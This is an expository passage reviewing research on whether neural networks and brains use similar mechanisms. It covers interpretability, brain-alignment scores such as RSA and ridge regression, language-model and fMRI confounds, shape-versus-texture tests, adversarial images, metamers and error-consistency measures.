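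Even if someone proved that a bird classifier and a birdwatcher both identify birds by comparing parts with remembered examples, that would only narrow down the kind of reason to look for. It would not show that the classifier called a particular bird a western grebe because of its red eye. Two birdwatchers can use the same method on the same bird while one goes by the eye and the other by the neck.

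Finding "red eye" among the network's internal numbers would not be enough either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a system contains from information that it uses. Researchers can identify an object's category from activity in many parts of a person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. A network and a brain could therefore score as similar because both contain the information that the eye is red, even if neither uses it to name the bird.

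Researchers usually test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and watching the output. But Hu and colleagues describe how, when one component of a language model is disabled, later components can partly make up for the loss. A component may therefore be important even if disabling it has only a small effect on the output.

Another problem for the brain argument is that nobody fully knows how the brain recognises a grebe. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, discusses the complaint that modelling the brain with a network amounts to "replacing one black box with another". The complaint applies equally to explaining a network by comparing it to the brain. If we learn that the two work alike, we still lack an explanation of the network, because we do not fully understand the brain either.

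Even with full access to a network, researchers cannot always single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person might work this out as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to check every circuit, or part of the network, that might do the job alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, all consistent with the activity of its units.

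So an explanation that matched a person's own steps could pass these checks, but so could thousands of others, most of them incompatible with one another. The number of explanations grew steeply with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues caution that results from toy networks may not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

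They also mention the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control what the network does.

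## Comparisons between networks and brain recordings

The brain argument depends on evidence that a network's internal activity resembles the brain's. Researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to people or animals, record the activity inside each, and summarize the comparison as a brain alignment score. Some record with electrodes, which pick up the firing of nerve cells. Many studies of people use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The blog post *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023) jokes that such scores turn a difficult philosophical question into a matter of getting a bigger number.

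### How the two main measures work

Linear prediction asks how well a simple formula can convert a network's activity into the brain's. Researchers set some pictures aside for testing and use the rest to fit one formula for each voxel or nerve cell:

*ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activities of the units in one layer while the network processes a picture, and *ŷ* is the predicted response of the voxel. The weights belong to the formula, and the network itself stays as it was. The researchers then apply the formula to the test pictures and calculate a score:

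*R*² = 1 − (average squared error of the formula) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean response)

A perfect formula scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the mean scores 0. A layer often has more units than there are pictures, so an unconstrained formula would fit the noise in the recordings. The usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The brain's response to the same picture also varies each time, so many studies report the score as a share of the "explainable" variance, the part not due to noise.

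The score measures only how well a network predicts a brain. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that a network may predict a brain well even when the brain predicts the network badly. This happens, for instance, when the network contains everything a voxel responds to and also much that the voxel ignores.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, researchers make a table of how different a network's patterns of activity are for every pair of pictures, often measured as one minus their correlation. They make the same table for the brain and then correlate the two tables, so they don't need to know which unit corresponds to which cell. Storrs and Kriegeskorte note that RSA can avoid fitting the thousands of weights that linear prediction needs, while linear prediction makes it easier to examine each voxel separately.

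Two systems can have matching tables for entirely different reasons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, imagine one system that registers only the shape of an object and another that registers only how its surface reflects light. With invented numbers for roundness and gloss, the two might respond to a balloon, a light bulb and a dog like this:

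| System | Balloon | Light bulb | Dog | Distance, balloon to bulb | Distance, balloon to dog | Distance, bulb to dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundness | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Gloss | 80 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

Every distance in the second row is five times the one above it, so the correlation between the tables is exactly 1. A linear formula also fits perfectly, because gloss equals five times roundness plus 35 for all three objects. Yet the two systems respond to entirely different properties.

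A tennis ball is round but not shiny, so adding one to the pictures reveals the difference. If its roundness is 9 and its gloss is 10, the formula predicts a gloss of 80, and the correlation over all six pairs of objects falls from 1 to −0.42. The match was perfect only because the round objects in the original pictures happened to be shiny. Testing on unseen pictures, as linear prediction does, helps only if some of them show objects that are round but not shiny, or shiny but not round.

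### Evidence that networks and brains converge

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared recordings from the higher visual cortex of monkeys with image networks that nobody had trained to resemble a brain. The better a network was at naming objects, the more accurately a linear formula predicted the responses of the monkeys' nerve cells from the network's activity. In the same year, as Storrs and Kriegeskorte recount, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found that the later layers of a network trained to categorise photographs matched the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, better than any of 27 simpler vision models did.

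Yamins and Nayebi also describe how early layers of a network tend to match early visual areas best, while later layers match later ones. They argue that this ordering rules out the explanation that networks match the brain only because a large enough set of features can be fitted to anything. Some single units also resemble single cells. Many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to stripes or edges at a particular angle, and units that respond in a very similar way appear in the early layers of networks trained only to label photographs.

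Brain-Score, a public benchmark launched in 2018, ranks networks by how well they predict a range of neural and behavioural data. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Brain-Scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but levelled off among the most accurate networks.

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in the human inferior temporal cortex than untrained ones. Fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved the match by another 124%. The networks had the relevant features, but in different proportions from the brain, and much of the agreement came from the researchers' fitting.

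*Universal dimensions of visual representation* also supports likeness. It separated each network's activity into components and examined which ones other networks share. The components that many networks had in common tended to resemble the brain most. This held in every layer, in every network and for every person scanned, and also when the researchers matched components one to one instead of fitting weights. Simulated data showed that the method did not force this outcome.

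Two theories try to explain why such different systems should agree. The contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Yamins set out in 2024, is the idea that hard tasks have few solutions. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed the same year, is about systems with different tasks. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text have more similar internal activity than one would expect, supposedly because pictures and sentences describe the same world. Yamins and Nayebi note that this similarity is much weaker than the similarity between two networks trained on the same task, and that the hypothesis still rests mostly on experiments.

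If the theorems that Yamins and Nayebi published in August 2026 apply to brains, it matters little how loose the similarity measure is, and the two suggest that the field stop searching for the right one. The theorems assume that networks contain no redundant units, and Yamins and Nayebi anticipate the objection that modern networks are oversized. They reply that the assumption concerns how many units in a layer the task requires, not how many weights the network has. Language models also keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. This makes the assumption plausible for some networks, but testing it would take experiments that remove units or narrow layers, which Yamins and Nayebi recommend. They can only speculate that the assumption holds for brains, on the grounds that redundancy would waste energy.

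Matching each unit in a network with one nerve cell is too strict a way to compare networks with brains, since even two people can differ by up to a factor of two in the number of cells in the neocortex. A very flexible formula may be too lenient, because it can make unlike systems look alike. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, therefore base their standard on comparisons between animals. They look for the strictest kind of conversion that still accurately predicts one animal's brain activity from another's. Using the same kind of conversion, a network's activity must then predict an animal's brain activity and be predictable from it, as would be true of any member of the species.

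In recordings from 31 mice, a method that matched individual cells did worst at predicting one mouse from the others. Linear prediction did better, and a version that also accounted for how a cell converts its summed input into a firing rate did better still. For people's fMRI responses to 1,000 pictures, ordinary ridge regression did best. Predicting the brain from the networks barely separated the candidate networks, but predicting the networks from the brain separated them clearly. In that second test, the best match was a network trained with an added constraint on how its units were arranged in space.

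Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction does not conflict with the ability to pick out a mechanism. Their evidence that the method can pick out a mechanism is mostly that it can tell one brain area, or one layer of a network, from another. This is weaker evidence than telling apart two mechanisms that could perform the same area's function. They also doubt whether their simulated "animals", copies of a network that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data, vary as real brains do.

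### Different networks with equal scores

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a network should resemble a brain as closely as one brain resembles another. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, applied this standard to 47 image and video networks. They used fMRI scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second clips, and kept 102 clips for testing.

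Several very different networks scored almost equally well. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn from video without labels, had the highest overall scores. Networks trained to match pictures with captions were close behind, as was one trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene. In most visual areas, several networks scored within the margin of error of the best one. A high score therefore doesn't show which of these designs, if any, the brain resembles. The same doubt applies to the brain-scan study by Rothermel and colleagues, which tested only one network.

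On linear prediction, the best networks equalled or beat the brain-to-brain score in almost every area. That score was probably a low standard, so the result is weak evidence that a video network is more like a person's visual cortex than another person's visual cortex is. One person's scan is a noisy predictor, whereas each network layer supplied 5,919 noise-free numbers to predict from. When Höfling and colleagues predicted each person from the average of the other nine, the reference score was substantially higher. RSA showed no such sign that networks had reached the ceiling.

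They then devised a test that covers several areas at once. A good model of V1 should match V1 well and later areas, which respond to more complex features, less well. So they measured how closely each area in one person's brain matched every visual area in another's. Each area had its own profile of matches, which was highly consistent from person to person. For six areas, the profiles also resembled a map of nerve-fibre connections from 1,065 other people more closely than expected by chance.

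No network reproduced these profiles as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA networks, which had ranked highest on the ordinary score, did poorly in most areas. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be among the best on both the ordinary score and the profile, few candidates remained for most areas. So two networks can predict V1 equally well but differ in how they relate to the rest of the visual system.

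The result also bears on contravariance. If hard tasks force systems toward similar solutions, networks that get better at seeing should keep becoming more like brains. Höfling and colleagues cite recent work by Linsley and colleagues in which this relationship no longer holds. They suspect that the earlier trend reflected general statistical regularities of natural scenes, which any visual system would pick up, and that the newest networks get their extra ability in ways the brain does not use. A defender of contravariance could answer that labelling photographs was never a hard enough task, or that the newest networks contain too many redundant units, but either answer would need its own evidence.

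The choice of measure can also change which network seems most like a brain. According to Yamins and Nayebi, Soni and colleagues scored a large set of networks with ridge regression, RSA and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares tables of similarities instead of distances. The ridge regression scores correlated at 0.73 with the RSA scores and at 0.67 with the CKA scores. A correlation of 0.73 means that one set of scores accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. The RSA and CKA scores correlated at just 0.64, although, according to The Transmitter, the two measures become formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that centres the data.

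Yamins and Nayebi suggest how a network and a brain could be alike despite a low RSA score. Suppose two networks both register roundness and gloss, but one has a hundred units for roundness and a single unit for gloss, and the other has the reverse. A linear formula can discount the copies. In RSA, however, the first network's distances depend almost entirely on roundness and the second's on gloss, so the tables disagree even though the features are the same. The tables could also disagree because electrodes sample some kinds of cell more than others. Yamins and Nayebi leave open which of these explains Soni and colleagues' findings. If they are right about copies, a low RSA score is no better a guide to mechanism than a high one.

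Scores based on the brain also agree poorly with scores based on behaviour. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* compared the two for networks listed on Brain-Score and found low correlations, some of them negative.

Deliberately changing a network's inner organisation is a direct way to find out what a score misses. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained 40 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In 20 of them, an extra training objective pushed each unit to specialise in one digit, whereas units in ordinary networks typically respond to several. Both kinds of network were right about 98.5% of the time.

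RSA did not distinguish specialised networks from ordinary ones. Ordinary networks scored 0.958 when compared with one another, and specialised networks scored 0.961 when compared with ordinary ones. The CKA score was 0.976 in both cases. Yet the specialised networks routed each digit through more separate pathways and were slightly less accurate under heavy blurring (28% against 32%). A measure that Bertram and colleagues designed to compare how units divide up the work fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

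These comparisons were between networks, so they reveal a weakness in the measures but do not show how any network compares with a brain. Recognising digits is also an easy task, and the contravariance principle predicts that easy tasks leave room for different solutions. However, the same study found a related problem in recordings from mice. A well-chosen 5% of the nerve cells was enough to bring the scores close to their ceiling, so the scores give little information about what the other 95% were doing.

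*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* adjusted activity directly to make it as similar as possible to brain data. A high similarity score did not guarantee that the activity carried the information needed for the task in the way the brain data did. The threshold for a good score also varied with the measure and the data.

Dujmović and colleagues took photographs of objects that other researchers had shown to macaques while recording from the inferior temporal cortex. They added a small patch to each photograph. The patch's position indicated the object's category, and categories that had produced similar activity in the monkeys had patches close together. A network trained on these pictures learned to rely on the patch alone and did no better than guessing without it.

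On pictures with the patch, this network's RSA score against the monkeys' brain activity equalled that of networks trained normally on photographs, even though the monkeys had seen no patches. The score dropped when the patch positions bore no relation to the monkeys' brain activity. The network and the cortex were responding to different things, as in the case of the balloon and the light bulb.

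Dujmović and colleagues needed to know the monkeys' responses to place the patches, and ordinary photographs aren't made that way. They argue that ordinary pictures can still contain similar coincidences because categories are nested. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an airplane, in shape, colour and texture. A network that relied on texture and a brain that relied on shape could therefore produce similar tables. This makes a misleading match plausible for real photographs, but it doesn't show how often one occurs. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) argue that linear prediction doesn't avoid this problem. They ran a controlled experiment on the same monkey recordings, which Brain-Score uses, and concluded that good predictions of the inferior temporal cortex are a poor measure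 of alignment.

### Language models and readers' brains

Language models predict brain activity too. In an influential 2021 study, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 models predicted brain recordings of people reading or listening. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, did best, and in one set of recordings it accounted for 100% of the explainable variance. They took this as evidence that the brain may also work by predicting the next word. Untrained models with random weights also did surprisingly well, and some researchers concluded that the design of these models is itself brain-like.

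Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings. They concentrated on two experiments, in which nine and six people read short passages and had their brains scanned once after each sentence. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so the second sentence of a passage might be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set. A formula could then score well just by identifying the passage.

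To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that recorded only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were, with no information about the words. With shuffled sentences, these features predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL in both experiments and accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one and 62.7% in the other. When the researchers kept whole passages out of the training set, the middle layers of GPT2-XL went from being the worst predictors to the best.

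They then used the stricter division to examine the untrained model. A sentence's length in words and its position in the passage predicted the scans better on their own than any combination that included the untrained model's activity. That activity could carry both kinds of information without any learning. The researchers represented each sentence by adding up the numbers for its words, and because the model's random calculations gave numbers that were positive on average, longer sentences had larger totals. GPT2-XL also adds a fixed pattern to each word according to its place in the text, so sentences in the same place have similar activity even when the patterns are random.

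Most of the trained model's success also came from simple features, namely sentence length, sentence position and a set of numbers for each word that stays the same in every context. Word meaning in context and sentence structure added a small amount. That addition may be the interesting part, but it is much smaller than a score of 100% suggests. The scans come from a few readers and the models are now old, so larger models and longer recordings could change these proportions.

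Other studies find more in the match than word meanings and position. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) scrambled the order of the words that a model received and measured how far its brain alignment fell. In principle the fall has three possible sources:

Δ = Δ(single words) + Δ(next-word prediction) + Δ(everything else)

Scrambling doesn't change the individual words, so the first term is zero. Any loss must come from the model becoming worse at predicting the next word or from something else, such as information carried by several words together. After further comparisons of this kind, the researchers concluded that something else does contribute. If so, the explanation Schrimpf and colleagues favoured is incomplete, although the match is more than an artefact.

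*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found that word position is key to brain alignment, and suggested that models which scored well without being given position information had learned to represent it anyway. The study also applied the same procedure to three networks of similar design trained on other kinds of data, and concluded that the match with the brain is specific to models trained on human language. Position alone is unlikely to explain this, since networks trained on other sequences can represent position too.

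A more recent paper, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), describes an experiment that altered language models to predict brain activity less well and then tested their command of language. The altered models' predictions were significantly worse for seven of the people whose scans the study used. These models also tended to do worse on linguistic tests, especially of meaning and grammar. The evidence is only suggestive, because one of the main comparisons narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance (*p* = 0.055) and the differences for meaning and grammar did not survive a correction for multiple tests. If the effect is real, what models share with brains is useful for language. Models and brains could still use it differently, because any system that handles language needs to keep track of which words it has met and how they combine.

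### Shared information, useful predictions and mechanisms

If a network predicts unseen brain responses well, and researchers have ruled out coincidences of timing and position, then its activity contains information about whatever drives the recorded cells. Yamins and Nayebi point out that functions this complicated would be very unlikely to match if drawn at random. They add that well-designed untrained networks are far from random in this sense and often predict the brain better than chance. A fair test of whether a network has learned anything brain-like therefore compares its predictions with those from an untrained network and from simple features such as sentence length.

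Prediction is also useful in itself. Researchers can test an experiment on a network before trying it on an animal. Yamins and Nayebi cite work from 2019 that used a network to design images for controlling groups of nerve cells. Höfling and colleagues call a network used this way a tool, which needs only to predict well. They reserve the word "model" for a network that works as the brain does, and think this stronger claim calls for stricter tests, including experiments in which researchers change something and observe the effect.

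A network can predict brain recordings very well and still be a poor model of the brain. The opinion paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* opens with a case in which the networks that best predicted a neural circuit did not match key properties of that circuit. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example, examining a leading network for predicting activity in the visual cortex of mice. Other researchers had trained the network directly on recordings of mice watching videos, and its predictions correlated with the responses at about 0.7 after correction for noise.

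The team showed the network the kind of moving stripes and patterns that physiologists show to mice, and measured how its units responded. The network's first layer mixed up these patterns, whereas activity in the mouse retina already separates them clearly. Its early layers also contained a large group of units that were strongly active whatever the pattern, and the retina has no such cells. A middle stage, in which signals loop back, came closest to V1. The final stages reproduced the complex responses of individual cells by combining many specialised features, which the team considers biologically implausible.

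Bertram and colleagues describe the network as only a "partial digital twin" of the mouse. Although its developers had fitted it to the mouse's brain, it reached its accurate predictions partly by means the brain does not use. An accurate prediction of a birdwatcher's brain activity therefore cannot establish that a bird classifier identifies a western grebe the way the birdwatcher does.

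## Experiments comparing the errors and strategies of networks and people

Suppose one classifier recognises western grebes by their red eyes and another by the ripples around them. If nearly all the test photographs show grebes on water, both will be right about equally often, and their accuracy will not reveal the difference, but a photograph of a grebe on land will. In controlled behavioural tests, researchers deliberately create such pictures by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same, or by making two features point to different answers, so that different strategies lead to different choices.

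Errors can also separate strategies. Two observers who each name 80% of pictures correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Error consistency, written *κ*, measures how far their agreement exceeds this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 84% of the pictures, *κ* is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. If they agree on only 68%, *κ* is 0, although each is still right 80% of the time.

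### Shape and texture

Ordinary photographs can't show whether a cat is recognized by its shape or its fur, because the two appear together. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it 22.1% of the time. Much of this difference came from training, since the same network design chose the shape 81% of the time when trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings.

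Later researchers found faults in this test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture also filled the background, which strengthened its signal, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 88 people tried to identify the shapes and textures, and they agreed much less about the textures. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from textures that people could not name. The score also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue, because a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

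Burgert and colleagues removed cues instead of setting them against each other. When they cut pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, ResNet-50 kept 28% of its original accuracy and people kept 76%. When they smoothed away the texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% and people kept 98%. They conclude that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. This conclusion corrects the popular summary of the 2018 result, but ResNet-50 still differed from people on both tests. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, came very close to people, keeping 76% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures and 95% on the smoothed ones.

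A harder test of whole shapes uses visual anagrams, in which the same 16 square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 networks and counted a pair as correct only when a network classified both objects correctly. Two networks with almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, 76% and 75%, scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams. The best networks approached human scores. Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly raised the older shape score, made little or no difference to anagram scores.

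Doshi and colleagues also looked inside one of the better networks for the cause of its success. Its score collapsed when they stopped the middle layers from passing information between distant parts of the picture, but blocking exchanges between neighbouring parts had little effect. This is better evidence about strategy than the score alone, because it shows that the network's success depended on combining information from distant parts.

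The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2018 recognised silhouettes much less often than people did. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 80 silhouettes from that study to 45 models, and 34 of them were more accurate than the human observers. But only four of the 34, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, matched the error consistency that people have with one another. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level. Most current models can recognise an object from its outline, but they tend to fail on different outlines from those that people get wrong.

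In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) extended the conflict design to seven kinds of cue. They tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, and collected ten human answers for every picture. In one test, they placed a word naming one object over a photograph of another. In a second, they merged the coarse, blurry structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the first cue in each pair.

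| Conflict | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left picture or right | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Foreground or background | 59.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.9 |
| Coarse structure or fine detail | 79.5 | 44.1 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Pictured object or written word | 67.5 | 93.4 | 56.7 | 88.0 |

The models differ from one another as much as they differ from people, so a claim that "AI sees like us" or "AI sees differently" means little unless it specifies the model and the cue. The cue a model uses also depends on its instructions. When Gavrikov and colleagues told Gemma-4-12B to go by the written word, it did so 98.7% of the time, up from 6.6%. Telling it to go by the coarse structure raised its use of that cue only from 44.1% to 56.5%. An explanation of a model's answer to one question may therefore be wrong about its answer to a differently worded question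 on the same picture. People don't always follow such instructions either. According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), people told to ignore the shape in the original pictures still chose it about 70% of the time.

### Adversarial images and metamers

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, like the panda photo that some networks label "gibbon". The usual method is to calculate how each pixel affects the network's scores and then change many pixels slightly to favour the wrong label.

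In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether such alterations are just noise. They altered each training picture until a network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as dogs marked "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also accompany cats in ordinary photographs, although people cannot see them.

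*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these patterns are useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) finds that they explain only some adversarial images. Crawford and colleagues checked whether an image that fooled one network also fooled four others that differed only in their random starting point. Images that did probably used a pattern that all five networks had learned from the data, while images that didn't probably exploited a blind spot in one network. Very small alterations often relied on blind spots, whereas larger ones mostly used predictive patterns. Routine changes such as cropping or a slight rotation restored the correct label for about 86% of the images designed to fool only one network. The study used fairly small networks and tiny pictures, so the proportions may differ in today's largest models.

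Researchers have disputed whether people respond to these patterns at all. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often guess which label a machine had given to such an image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement between people and machines was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers. Many of the images looked plainly strange, so people could make educated guesses.

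In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used subtler alterations. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even when neither showed a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" a few percentage points more often than chance, even with unlimited viewing time. Human vision evidently picks up some of the same information as networks do, but that information rarely determines what people see, whereas it can completely change a network's answer.

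Jenelle Feather and colleagues described model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to a natural picture or sound, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity. The network responded to the resulting metamer as it did to the original, but when the team matched a late layer, people often could not recognise the metamer at all. Adversarial images have the opposite effect, since they look the same as the original to people but change the network's response.

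Qian, Geisler and Wei note in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that networks trained to resist adversarial images produce metamers that people recognise more easily. A gap between people and networks remained. Other networks also often failed to recognise the same metamers, which suggests that some of the differences a network ignores are specific to that network rather than required by the task. If a bird classifier labels a metamer "western grebe" and nobody can find an eye in it, a visible red eye is not necessary for that label.

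### Where people and networks look

Abhishek Das and colleagues (2016) blurred photographs and let people sharpen the parts they needed to answer a question. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, they report a correlation of about 0.62 between different people's maps of these parts, but only about 0.26 between people's maps and maps of attention weights from the networks of the time.

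Thomas Fel, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and a colleague made a larger comparison in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022). They compared maps of the image regions that people found important for recognising an object with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's score. Across 84 networks, they found a trade-off in which the maps for the most accurate networks were becoming less like the human maps.

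Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, made networks rely more on shape by training them on pictures that were at first blurred, faint and low in colour. The pictures gradually improved, imitating human vision from birth to the age of 25. The resulting network relied on regions spread over the whole object, whereas a normally trained one relied more on small patches or the background. The new network's shape score on pictures like those of Geirhos and colleagues was 0.90, compared with 0.34 after normal training and about 0.96 for adults. It found only 36% of the abstract shapes hidden in scenes, which people recognise effortlessly, but much larger models of the time did worse, including GPT-4o with 15%.

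A person and a network may use different strategies even when maps of the image regions they rely on match. A birdwatcher and a classifier might both depend on a grebe's head, but the birdwatcher might look at the colour of the eye while the classifier uses the edge of the black cap. The network's map may also misrepresent what the network relies on, since some methods for making such maps fail basic checks.

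### Whether better networks become more like people

Early results suggested that networks would become better models of human vision as they became more accurate. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre found that, on three benchmarks, networks' agreement with primate perception and brain activity had levelled off, and in some cases fallen, as the networks reached or passed human accuracy. They suspect that the newest networks use strategies that primates do not.

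Qian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a measure called decision variable correlation. They used recordings from two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and faces, they found the combination of nerve-cell responses that best separated the two, which gave each picture a position on a scale from "clearly a car" to "clearly a face". They did the same with activity in a late layer of each network, and correlated the positions after correcting for noise.

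The monkeys only watched the pictures and made no choices, so their "decisions" are what an ideal decoder could extract from about 100 cells in each animal. These decisions correlated at 0.57 between the two monkeys, but at an average of only 0.29 between a monkey and a network, across 43 networks trained on ImageNet. More accurate networks matched the monkeys less well. Training on adversarial images (0.27) or on larger collections of pictures (0.24) did not raise the correlation.

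Earlier work based on *κ* had found that networks trained on larger collections made more human-like errors. Qian and colleagues trace part of this conflict to the arithmetic of *κ*. If the accuracies of two observers differ by *d*, their error consistency cannot exceed

*κ*(max) = (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²)

With a difference of 30 percentage points, the limit is 0.49 / 1.09, or about 0.45. A network can therefore become more consistent with people as its accuracy approaches theirs, without adopting their strategy, and less consistent once its accuracy exceeds theirs. Differences in accuracy may explain some of the shortfall that Athreya and Malladi found on silhouettes, but not all of it, because several models fell short despite being as accurate as the four that matched people.

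Choices alone also often fail to identify the network that made them. In a 2025 test, Avitan and Golan often attributed one network's choices to another, especially when they had less data. With 100,000 judgements, a typical size for a small experiment of this kind, they identified the right network less than half the time. They repeatedly attributed other networks' choices to one version of CLIP. Letting their formula adjust each network more freely improved the predictions but made the networks harder to tell apart. They recommend choosing pictures on which the candidate networks disagree.

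### The dispute over benchmarks

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a more general case for controlled experiments in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). Researchers often call networks the best models of human vision because they predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models do. Bowers and colleagues object that the benchmarks behind this claim mostly use photographs that were not varied to test a hypothesis, so a network can predict human responses from features that merely accompany the ones people use. They found that networks explained almost none of the results of psychology experiments that do vary one thing at a time.

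The journal published the paper by Bowers and colleagues with replies from many other researchers. James DiCarlo and colleagues argued that a science of vision needs models that work on any image and a common scheme for evaluating them. On this view, researchers should add the psychological findings to the benchmarks rather than abandon the benchmarks. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of some networks does not count against the whole approach. Linsley and Serre accepted many of the failures and suggested addressing them with better training data and learning methods. Bowers and colleagues responded that networks would be important to future models of vision, but that many existing claims of similarity were unjustified.

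Later studies by Doshi and colleagues and by Gavrikov and colleagues combined controlled pictures with scores for many models on a common scale. The faults in the original test of shape and texture show that a controlled experiment can have hidden confounds. But other researchers could find those faults because the experiment tested a specific claim about a specific cue, which an overall score for predicting human responses does not do.

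### Training on human judgements

Researchers can make networks more human-like by training them on human judgements. When Avitan and Golan fitted their 20 networks to human odd-one-out judgements, all 20 became more like people in which objects they treated as similar. Several predicted human choices almost as well as is possible given how much people disagree with one another. However, the fitting adjusted only the outputs of each network's final layer. It did not change how the network computed those outputs, including any use of patterns that people cannot see.

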